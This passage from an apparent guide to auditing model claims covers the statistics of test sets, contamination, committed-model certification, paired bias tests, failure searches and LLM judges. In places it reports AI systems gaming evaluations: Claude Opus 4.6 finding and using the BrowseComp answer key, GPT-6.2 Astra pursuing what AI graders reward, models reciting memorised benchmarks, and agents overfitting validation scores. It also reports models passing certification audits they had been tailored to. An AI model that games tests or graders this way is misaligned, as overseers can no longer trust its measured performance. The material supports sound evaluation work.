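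The auditor also has to turn the margin into a pass mark. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) suggests passing a model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ, where t is the permitted error rate and δ is an allowance for chance. With 10,000 items and an allowance of 2 points, a model with a true error rate of t or less has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. If t is 5%, the pass mark is 7%, and a pass shows only that the true error rate is probably no higher than 9%. An auditor who wants to certify a true error rate of at most 5% with the same confidence must lower the pass mark to 3%, and will then fail some compliant models.

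### What the interval leaves out

A result of 95% plus or minus 1.4 points supports the claim that whatever produced these predictions would be right on about 93.6% to 96.4% of inputs from the population. The claim depends on four conditions: the auditor drew the items independently, the labels are correct, the model had not seen the items, and the population has not changed since. The formulas assume all four, so the reported interval does not widen when one of them fails.

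Items that come in batches are not independent. The lender's files may come from 100 brokers who each submitted ten similar applications, and a model that misjudges one of a broker's clients will tend to misjudge the rest. The usual survey correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same batch. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 files carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. Errors that bunch by broker, branch or date are a sign of this dependence. The auditor can then apply the correction or, better, sample one file per broker from a larger pool.

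Wrong labels bias the score. If 3% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time will score about 92.3%, and a perfect model will score 97%. A larger test set narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias. Wrong labels can also raise the score, for example when the provider trained the model on labels from the same clerks and it learned their mistakes. To detect label errors, the auditor can have a second person label a random subset without seeing the first labels or the model's answers. If the two sets of labels often disagree, the auditor needs to settle the disputed items before scoring.

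Even a perfect sample goes out of date. A recession changes who applies for loans and who repays, so next year's accuracy may fall outside an interval calculated this year. Small differences in how people collect data can also affect accuracy. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, summarise studies in which researchers rebuilt well-known image tests from fresh data. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but their absolute accuracy changed. An auditor can check for change by comparing recent inputs, such as income or loan size, with those in the test set. The auditor should report the dates of the population the finding covers, and draw a new sample when those dates have passed or the inputs have visibly changed.

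### Repeated scoring on the same items

A provider that fails an audit will usually change the model and ask for another try. If the auditor reuses the same items, the provider may pass without improving the model, because even a provider that never sees the items can learn something about the labels from its scores.

Designing models in response to earlier scores is a bigger problem than testing many models. If a provider has 1,000 models ready before the auditor draws 1,000 items, the auditor multiplies the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by 1,000, and the margin that covers all the models grows from 4.3 to 7.3 percentage points. This calculation fails if the provider uses earlier scores to design later models, because those models then depend on the sample.

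Blum and Hardt illustrate the leak with random guesses. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no labels, as in their experiment, and someone submits 1,000 sets of answers chosen by coin toss. Each set gets about half the items right. The person discards the sets that scored below half. The remaining 500 or so match the hidden labels slightly better by chance, and are right on about 50.6% of items on average. For each item, the person then takes the majority answer among these sets. The small advantages add up, and the majority answers match about 61% of the 4,000 labels, though they would be right only half the time on fresh items. The score therefore overstates accuracy by about 11 points, while Hoeffding's margin for 4,000 items is about 2 points.

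Even an honest developer can overfit to a fixed test set by keeping every change that raises the score, including those that raise it by luck. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even without repeated testing, a single model's score on 100 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

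Overfitting shows up as scores that keep rising on the old items but not on a fresh sample. The most direct remedy is to score each attempt on a fresh sample. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, uses a method that needs less new data. It shows competitors their scores on one part of the hidden labels during the competition, then ranks them on another part, whose scores it withholds until the end.

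Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much each score reveals about the test labels. It releases a new score only if the model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so small lucky gains produce no feedback. Since a score can improve by that margin only so many times between 0 and 100%, the released scores together contain little information about the labels. After k submissions on a test set of n examples, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n) with ordinary scoring, but only with the cube root of log(kn)/n under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition through the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed.

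Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a related method for an analyst who has a training set as well as a hidden one. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the analyst's result on the training set with the result on the hidden set. If the two are close, it only confirms the analyst's result; otherwise, it returns the hidden-set result with random noise added. The hidden set can then support a very large number of checks, as long as only a limited number of them find that the two results differ.

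A simple way for an auditor to apply the same idea is to return only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Before the tenth attempt, the provider has learned only that the first nine failed. It could therefore have chosen all ten models before the auditor drew the sample, so the calculation for models fixed in advance applies. On 1,000 items, the margin grows from 4.3 points for one attempt to 5.5 for ten. The margin grows more when the provider gets feedback about improvements. Bertran and colleagues allow up to 50 submissions on 5,000 items and tell the developer only whether each one beat the best so far. Their margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

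Researchers disagree about how often reusing a test set does real damage. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, and found that agents who received only the one-bit answers did at least as well as agents who saw full scores. This suggests that successful models depend little on fine detail in the scores. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else, validation scores were more than 10% better than held-out scores at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

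Allouah and Duchi argue for more caution with language models because developers see separate scores for many tasks. A model that is mediocre overall can still set a record on some combination of tasks, so the developer gets useful feedback far more often. In theory, the number of test items needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions rather than its logarithm. They simulated deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. With task-by-task feedback, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new overall records.

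No auditor would allow a lender 32,768 attempts, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But most of the reassuring evidence comes from researchers and competitors working in the ordinary way. A company whose product launch depends on passing has more reason to exploit the scores, so the auditor should limit the number of attempts and withhold the score breakdown until the end.

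### Test items in the training data

The provider of a language model may have trained it on the test items before the audit began, perhaps without knowing it. Researchers call this contamination. Developers collect vast amounts of training text from the web, which contains the best-known benchmarks, often with their answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to filter out.

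One way to measure contamination is to search the training text for test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large public training corpus, and classed as contaminated 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found all 753 rows of a test about women's participation in the labour force, including the answers, in a training corpus for models that make predictions from tables. A lender's auditor who tested a model on a public credit dataset could run into the same problem.

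Finding a test item in a training corpus does not show how much it raised the score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by training two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. The first was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The second was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. The effect can be far larger when a model is trained on little besides test items. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), small models trained on public test sets scored over 99% on a set of legal tasks where the best model on the public leaderboard scored 75.7%.

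Auditors often cannot see a model's training text, but the model's output can reveal contamination. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four base models (models with only their initial training) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers and sometimes in the original order. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. One of ERNIE's reproductions included the original's misspelling "examble".

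Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, giving no credit for items a model had reproduced. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17, the highest of the four, to 68.55, the lowest. This correction is harsh because a model might have been able to solve an item it had memorised. On OpenBookQA, a science test, ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of the items and its corrected score was 14.2%, so it got about 97% of the remaining items right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same calculation gives about 86% on the items it did not reproduce, compared with 91% overall. Those remaining items may also have been in the training data, since a model can learn from an item without reciting it. A contaminated test therefore can't show how good the model is.

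Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can show a different sign by stating grading rules that are missing from their instructions. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it included four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked but the instructions never mentioned. An automatic judge found at least one such rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3.

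Altering the tasks is another way to check for contamination. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed slightly, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, so a drop is better evidence of contamination if a model known to be uncontaminated does not show it.

A model may have been trained on the test items even if none of these signs appear. The reliable remedy is to write new items after the provider has frozen the model, and never to publish them. If the provider runs the model, it receives the questions, so the auditor should treat those items as used. New items must also come from the population of questions the auditor wants the score to cover. If a developer trains heavily on questions in the style of a well-known exam, without seeing the exam itself, the model's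 score will be accurate for questions of that style but may overstate its ability on anything else.

### A test set the provider knows in advance

Some auditors use public data or show the provider the test set before the audit. The provider can then target those items. Luck and colleagues examined this behaviour under cryptographic certification schemes. In most of these schemes, the provider gives the auditor a commitment, a cryptographic seal that binds the provider to one model without revealing it. The provider then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a stated result is correct and reveals nothing else. For example, a lender could prove that its committed model is 95% accurate on the auditor's 1,000 files without handing over the model.

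Luck and colleagues produced models that passed such an audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit set but scored under 30% on fresh data from the same population. In their fairness experiments, the demographic parity gap was close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 points on other data. The proofs were valid in every case because they covered only the results on the audit set, which the models did achieve.

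Most of these experiments used decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple tests, on six public datasets, two of them about credit. The results for neural networks are preliminary, so the difference might be smaller for a large language model. The weakness does not depend on the type of model, though. As the example of the two loan models that agreed on all 1,000 files showed, a model's predictions on a fixed set do not determine its behaviour on other inputs, and a provider that knows the set can exploit this. Luck and colleagues report that knowing a small fraction of the audit set can be enough.

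An auditor also cannot count on spotting the problem in the training data. Luck and colleagues ran standard statistical tests, which regularly indicated that the manipulated training data and the audit data came from the same distribution. A large difference between scores on known and fresh items is a more telling sign, but an auditor can only see it by drawing fresh items.

Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable outright. The other three do not specify when the provider sees the test data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would expose the schemes to the same problem. The finding concerns what the schemes guarantee, and Luck and colleagues stress that they did not find the cryptography itself broken.

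Their remedy is to have the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data at random. The auditor then sends the data to the provider, who proves the committed model's score on it. A good commitment is binding, meaning that the provider cannot later substitute another model, and hiding, meaning that the auditor learns nothing about the model from it. In a simple version, the provider publishes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the model file combined with a secret random number. Because the model is fixed before the sample is drawn, it cannot depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again even if the provider is dishonest.

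An auditor can follow the same order without zero-knowledge proofs by taking a commitment and then collecting predictions in the ordinary way, but will need some other check that the predictions came from the committed model. For the statistics to be valid, the provider must commit before it learns anything about the items, so an auditor can still use a sample drawn before the commitment if it has stayed secret.

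One of the nine schemes, which Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2022, already required the provider to commit to its model before seeing the test set. The customer commits to the test set, so it cannot swap in harder items later, and both pay a deposit. The customer then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy.

An auditor still needs fresh test data even if the provider also commits to its training data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built a system in which the provider publishes commitments to its data and weights and proves that it trained the model on that data. They report audit costs as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. But they state that the system does not protect against manipulated training data, so a provider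 can choose data to mislead the auditor and still truthfully prove that it trained the model on that data.

Under the new order, the auditor needs new test items for each model, because the provider usually sees the items during the audit. As alternatives, Luck and colleagues mention further cryptography that keeps the items hidden even while the model runs on them, and continuous auditing on the inputs that real users send. They also found that fresh test data does not fix one of the vulnerable schemes, which certifies that the provider used a privacy-protecting training method and involves no test set.

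### Where a fixed test set is the better choice

Once an auditor has a sound, labelled sample, the rest of the evaluation takes little work. The provider doesn't have to share its weights, which removes the objection that providers raise most often. Anyone with the predictions and labels can repeat the calculation and should get the same score, whereas two people who question a chatbot freely may get quite different results.

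Testing several models on the same items also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one model scores 95% and another 94% on separate samples of 1,000 items. The usual margin of error on the difference is 2 points, so the auditor can't tell which model is better. If both models answered the same 1,000 items, the auditor can set aside the items that both got right or both got wrong. If only the first model was right on 15 items and only the second on 5, the difference is still 1 point, but the margin of error falls to about 0.9 points, which is just enough to favour the first model. Blum and Hardt use a similar paired test in a version of the Ladder to gain this precision.

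A random sample is also better evidence of an average, such as a selection rate in New York's bias audits, than a targeted search for failures. Suppose an auditor sends 200 applications close to a suspected income threshold and finds 30 unjustified refusals. Those failures are real, but they don't show that the model wrongly refuses 15% of applicants, because the auditor picked applications that were likely to fail.

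## Testing a model on inputs the auditor chooses

The auditor has to send the model new inputs to test a claim about the effect of changing one detail, or about a failure that doesn't appear in any existing file. The auditor should first record the model version, settings and tools being tested and how many times each input will run, then choose the kind of query that fits the claim. If the auditor finds failures by searching for them, a fresh random sample is needed to find out how common they are.

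### Fixing the setup first

The setup alone can change a model's score by about 30 points. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

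The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model. A harness determines which tools the model can use and what it retains between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

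OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, that model scored only 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup allows fair comparisons.

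ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
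| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. This could be a quirk of the model or of one run, and we can't tell which from the figures because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are also each the highest of six scores. Picking the highest favours lucky runs, so an auditor should either name the setting before seeing any scores or publish every score, as ARC Prize did.

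The choice of harness depends on the claim being tested. The standard harness suits a claim that compares models from different providers. For a claim about what customers get, the auditor should copy the setup customers use, which for the lender includes any hand-written rules around the model. In either case, the auditor should record enough detail for another auditor to repeat the test.

| What to record | For a loan model | For a language model |
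|---|---|---|
| Version | The model file and its date | The exact version name, not a label such as "latest" |
| Settings | The approval threshold | Reasoning effort, length limit, and temperature (how random the output is) |
| Surroundings | Hand-written rules and data look-ups | System prompt, harness and memory |
| Tools | Any live credit search | Web search, code execution |
| Repeats | One, if a trial shows that the same input always gets the same decision | A number chosen beforehand |
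| Missing answers | How the auditor counts errors and rejected forms | How the auditor counts refusals and timeouts |

The version name is only the provider's word, and checking it is a separate task.

ARC Prize gives a model no tools unless the test's published configuration declares them, and it rules out web search because a model could leak hidden questions onto the web. A model with web access may also look up the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 found and used the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research. If the auditor allows tools, the finding applies to the model and tools together. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own maze solver and board readers, and ARC Prize reported that run separately.

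### Fresh random inputs for an average

To check a claim about an average, the auditor draws inputs at random from the target population and averages the results. The margins of error are the same as for a fixed test set, but inference access lets the auditor choose a sample size to suit the claim. The auditor also doesn't need to wait for labels to measure something like an approval gap.

If the auditor draws n applications from each of two groups with approval rates p₁ and p₂, a margin of ε on the gap requires roughly

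n = (1.96/ε)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ]

If the approval rates are 70% and 60%, the auditor needs about 4,300 applications from each group to estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points, and about 17,300 to estimate it to within 1 point. The auditor has to fix the sample size beforehand or use a statistical method designed for early stopping. An auditor who keeps sampling until the gap drops below the limit may stop on a chance result when the true gap is still above it.

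With a chatbot, the harder problem is sampling the prompts that customers actually type. The provider holds the real conversations, and privacy may prevent the auditor from sampling them. The auditor can use a public collection of prompts instead, but the average then describes the model's behaviour on those prompts, which may differ greatly from what customers type.

### Matched pairs for the effect of one feature

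Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the lender's model treats an application differently according to sex. The auditor draws 1,000 applications at random and submits each one twice, once marked as a man's and once as a woman's, with everything else identical. The decisions on the 1,000 pairs might be:

| | Woman's version approved | Woman's version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version approved | 640 | 22 |
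| Man's version refused | 6 | 332 |

The model approves 66.2% of the applications as men's and 64.6% as women's, a difference of 1.6 points. The 972 pairs with matching decisions say nothing about which sex the model favours. That leaves 28 pairs in which the decision changed. If sex made no systematic difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 is

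2 · [ C(28, 22) + C(28, 23) + … + C(28, 28) ] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.004

where C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 28. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data. A probability of 0.4% is good evidence that the model favours men.

Pairing the applications lets the auditor detect this small difference. The margin of error is about 1 point, so the effect on approval rates is between roughly 0.6 and 2.6 points. If the auditor had sent 1,000 men's applications and 1,000 different women's applications, the margin would have been about 4.2 points, too large to distinguish a 1.6-point difference from chance.

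If the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same output, one changed decision proves that sex affected the result for that application, without a statistical test. From the 28 changed decisions, the auditor can also estimate that sex affects the decision in about 2.8% of applications, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 4.0%. The auditor can use McNemar's test to check whether the changes favour one sex across the population. If the model's outputs are partly random, some decisions would change even between two identical copies of an application, so the auditor needs the test to show that sex has any effect.

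The 1.6-point effect is much smaller than the 10-point gap in approval rates in the lender's old files. Both figures can be right, because the gap compares different people, who also differ in income and debts, while the applications in each pair differ only in the sex recorded on the form. A model that isn't given the applicant's sex would pass the paired test, yet could still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. Passing is therefore evidence that changing this field has little effect on the decision, but not that the model treats men and women equally.

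The altered application also has to make sense. If a file mentions maternity leave, changing the applicant's sex to male produces an application that no real applicant would submit. With a chatbot, auditors often signal sex through a first name, but a name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. Using many names for each sex makes it less likely that one name's other associations explain the result.

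### Varied wording and difficulty for stability

A model can answer a question correctly in one form and wrongly in another. To test for this, the auditor rewords each question in several ways without changing its meaning and compares the scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In that work, scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question.

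An overall average can hide such a difference. A model that is always right with one wording and always wrong with the other scores 50%, and so does a model that is right half the time with each. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average can hide a difference between any two kinds of context. The auditor should therefore report a score for each wording and the largest difference between them. The auditor must also grade every wording by the same rule, because a stricter rule for one could create the difference.

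If an auditor asks a model 50 questions in four wordings each, the 200 answers are not independent, because a question that is hard in one wording tends to be hard in the others. The auditor can use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for this. The auditor draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all four answers to each. After recalculating the result for a thousand such draws, the auditor reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

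The auditor can vary difficulty in the same systematic way. The lender's auditor might take 200 applications and raise the sum requested in 20 steps of £1,000. If a model refuses an applicant one sum, it should also refuse them any larger sum, so refusing £9,000 and then approving £10,000 would be a fault. The auditor might then claim that such reversals affect at most 2% of applications, for sums in the range tested. That claim wouldn't cover reversals caused by changes in income or the length of the loan.

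### Searching for failures

In an adaptive search, the auditor uses each answer to choose the next input. If a model narrowly refuses an application, the auditor can use the score to decide how to change the application. With a chatbot, the auditor might take a request that the model almost answered and rephrase it until the model complies. This kind of search can support a claim that a failure exists, because one confirmed case is enough.

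Confirming a failure means running the same input again under the recorded settings. Repeating the run matters most when outputs are random. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That reply is a real failure, but readers need to know that it took up to 300 attempts, so the auditor should record the number of attempts along with the input and output.

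The share of search queries that produce failures mostly measures how well the auditor searches. A good search concentrates nearly all its queries near failures, so its failure rate can approach 100% even if customers almost never encounter the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues likewise hold that evidence that a model can do something under test conditions does not by itself show how often it does so in use.

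Statisticians can sometimes correct for a deliberate choice of inputs. If the auditor picks inputs at random with known probabilities q(x), while customers send them with probabilities D(x), and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

failure rate in use ≈ average of f(x) · D(x)/q(x)

For example, suppose applications near the income threshold make up 1% of real applications but half of the auditor's. Each failure among them gets a weight of 1/50. The formula works only if q(x) is known and is above zero wherever failures occur. An adaptive search normally meets neither condition, because the auditor chooses inputs by hunch and never tests most of the population.

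The dependable way to estimate the failure rate in use is to stop searching and draw a new random sample. Suppose the auditor suspects from the search that the model wrongly refuses people with two employers. The auditor first writes down what counts as a failure, such as refusing an applicant who meets the lender's published criteria, then submits 3,000 new applications drawn at random and finds six failures. The estimated failure rate in use is 0.2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%.

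The search result can also let the auditor do the follow-up with far fewer queries than the general sample needs. The auditor can count applicants with two employers from the lender's records without running the model. Suppose they account for 400 of 40,000 recent applications, or 1%. The auditor then submits 200 of the 400, chosen at random, and finds 50 unjustified refusals, or 25%. Multiplying 1% by 25% gives 0.25% of all applications, with a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.3%. This estimate counts only one kind of failure, so the total rate could be higher.

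### Choosing queries to estimate a gap

An auditor who knows enough about the model can also estimate an average by planning the queries carefully. Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang developed this idea for the demographic parity gap in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They assume that the auditor knows the population and the family the model belongs to, such as all rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, but not which member of the family the lender uses.

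Their basic algorithm keeps a list of every model in the family that agrees with the answers so far. It computes the largest and smallest gap that any model on the list would produce. If the two are within 2ε, it stops and reports the midpoint, which is off by at most ε. Otherwise it chooses the query that will leave the least work if it gets the less helpful answer.

Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above a single income threshold. With seven queries, the halving search described earlier places the threshold in a band less than £800 wide. The auditor can then use the incomes of men and women in the population to calculate the gap between their approval rates. If the gap ranges from 9.6 to 10.4 points across the band, the auditor reports 10 points, with an error of at most 0.4. With approval rates of 70% and 60%, a random sample would need about 108,000 applications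 from each group for that precision.

How many queries the auditor saves depends on the assumed family of models. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, so reducing the error from 10 points to 1 point takes about 100 times as many. For some families of weighted-sum rules with d inputs, and a well-behaved population, learning the whole model takes on the order of d · log(1/ε) queries, so the same improvement only about doubles the number. But if the family is so rich that the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about any other, choosing queries carefully saves little. The method can also lead the auditor to a confident but wrong answer if the lender's model lies outside the assumed family, for example because somebody added a special rule for one district.

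*Active Fairness Auditing* also covers the case where the lender changes the model after the audit but keeps every answer the auditor has seen. Suppose there are 200 possible women applicants and the model family includes every possible combination of decisions on them. The auditor queries 100 at random and gets a good estimate of the women's approval rate. The lender can then switch to a model that gives the same decisions on those 100 but different ones on the rest, which can move the gap by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an estimate "manipulation-proof" if it is within ε of the gap for every model in the family that fits the recorded answers.

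This stronger guarantee can take more queries than an ordinary estimate, and the best deterministic algorithm for it needs an impractical amount of computation. Yan and Zhang therefore offer a randomised version that uses nearly as few queries and relies on standard learning routines. Its guarantee still covers only changes to another model in the same family.

Later researchers extended the approach to other measures. Earlier practical methods reconstruct an approximation of the model and then calculate the gap from it, but *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) skips the reconstruction. In its experiments on individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar treatment, the auditor outperformed random sampling at every degree of similarity tested. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* addresses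 the largest disparity among several groups, which is harder because the auditor needs reliable information about all of them. It also keeps the sign of the disparity, so the result shows which group does worse.

An auditor can also save queries by learning from other models. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of varying size on artificial data, then used most of them to train a neural network to estimate a model's gap using 4 to 100 queries. A real auditor rarely has hundreds of similar models with known gaps, and the estimates could be poor if the lender's model differs from those used in training.

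When a claim may lead to a fine, a plain random sample is often worth the extra queries because it requires no assumption about how the model works and a court can follow the calculation.

### Audits written by a model

Writing test conversations for a language model can take people weeks, so auditors increasingly give the job to another model. Anthropic's *Bloom* (2025) is an open-source tool that starts from a written description of a behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when asked to judge between options. One model reads the description and writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. It then simulates the user, and any tools the scenario needs, in conversations with the model under test. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

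Anthropic ran Bloom on 16 models and four behaviours, including sycophancy towards delusional users and sabotage under instruction. Each test used 100 scenarios and ran three times. The main result was the share of conversations that scored at least 7. Because the scenarios were designed to provoke the behaviour, this share can be used to compare models under equal provocation but not to estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour. The model may also detect that a contrived scenario is a test.

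Anthropic checked Bloom for false alarms in two ways. First, it instructed a model to behave in one of ten odd ways and tested whether Bloom could distinguish it from the ordinary model. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten. In the remaining case, self-promotion, the ordinary model scored about as high. People who read the conversations found that it did promote itself at a similar rate, so the score was not a false alarm. Second, Anthropic had people score 40 conversations and compared their scores with those of several judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

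Even with a high correlation, a judge can raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain it, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. About 20 of the 29 flagged conversations are then false alarms. People can catch these by reading every flagged conversation before the auditor reports it. They can also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the judge missed.

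### Disagreeing graders and random answers

Human graders make mistakes too, and high agreement between them can be misleading. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 200 replies as harmful and agree on 170 of the 200. Agreement of 85% sounds good. But if each had marked 10% of the replies at random, they would still agree on 82%, because most replies would escape both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

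kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score here is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two graders both call a reply harmful in only five cases. When graders agree this little, the auditor should rewrite the grading rule with examples and have the same people grade a new batch before counting anything.

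Another weakness of using a model as a judge is that the model under test may learn to produce outputs that it scores highly. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Auditors can look for this by comparing the judge with human graders on outputs from the model under test, rather than from an older model. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty from judge scores separately from sampling uncertainty.

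When a model's outputs are random, the auditor has to decide how to divide the queries between new inputs and repeats. New inputs usually give more information about an average, since repeating an input only reduces the uncertainty about the model's behaviour on that input. Testing a claim about one application requires repeats. Suppose a language model approves an application 8 times out of 10 when the applicant is described as a man and 5 times out of 10 when the applicant is described as a woman. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time, so the auditor can't conclude that the applicant's gender affects the decision. If the counts were 80 and 50 out of 100, a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

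Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's output less random, but customers may use a different setting. An auditor who makes a claim about what customers experience has to test the model at the setting they use.

### Query limits and private questions

Queries also cost money. ARC Prize caps a single run on its hidden tasks at $10,000, yet the GPT-6 Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. An auditor who runs out of money or reaches the provider's rate limit halfway through may end up with results for only the easier inputs. Running the inputs in random order is sensible because an interrupted test then still leaves a random sample. The auditor should also set aside queries for the follow-up sample before starting a search, because the search could otherwise use them all.

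Every query to a hosted model also hands the auditor's question to the provider, which could train its next version on it. ARC Prize deals with this by dividing its hidden tasks into two sets:

- The semi-private set is for testing commercial models through their providers' servers. Providers must agree to retain none of the data. ARC Prize still accepts that some tasks may leak over time.
- The private set is open only to a few trusted parties, and ARC Prize uses it to rank the final entries in its competition.

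Competitors in the ARC-AGI-2 contest hand over their programs, so the organisers can run them on the private tasks without sending those tasks to a model provider. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest. During that contest, ARC Prize showed running scores on the semi-private set and reported results on the private set only once, after entries had closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the best reached 91.25%.

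A provider such as OpenAI does not hand over its model, so its scores depend on an agreement, which is weaker protection against leaks. ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Providers can freely train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This signal is imperfect because a model that has become good at such tasks in general will also score about the same on both sets. ARC Prize also replaces its tests roughly once a year.

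An auditor can build a better check by writing twice as many questions as the first test needs and splitting them in half at random. The auditor sends one half to the provider now and keeps the other on a local computer. When the provider releases its next version, the auditor tests it on both halves. The halves are equally difficult on average, so if the new version does clearly better on the half the provider already had, those questions probably entered its training data.

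## What a clean result from queries leaves open

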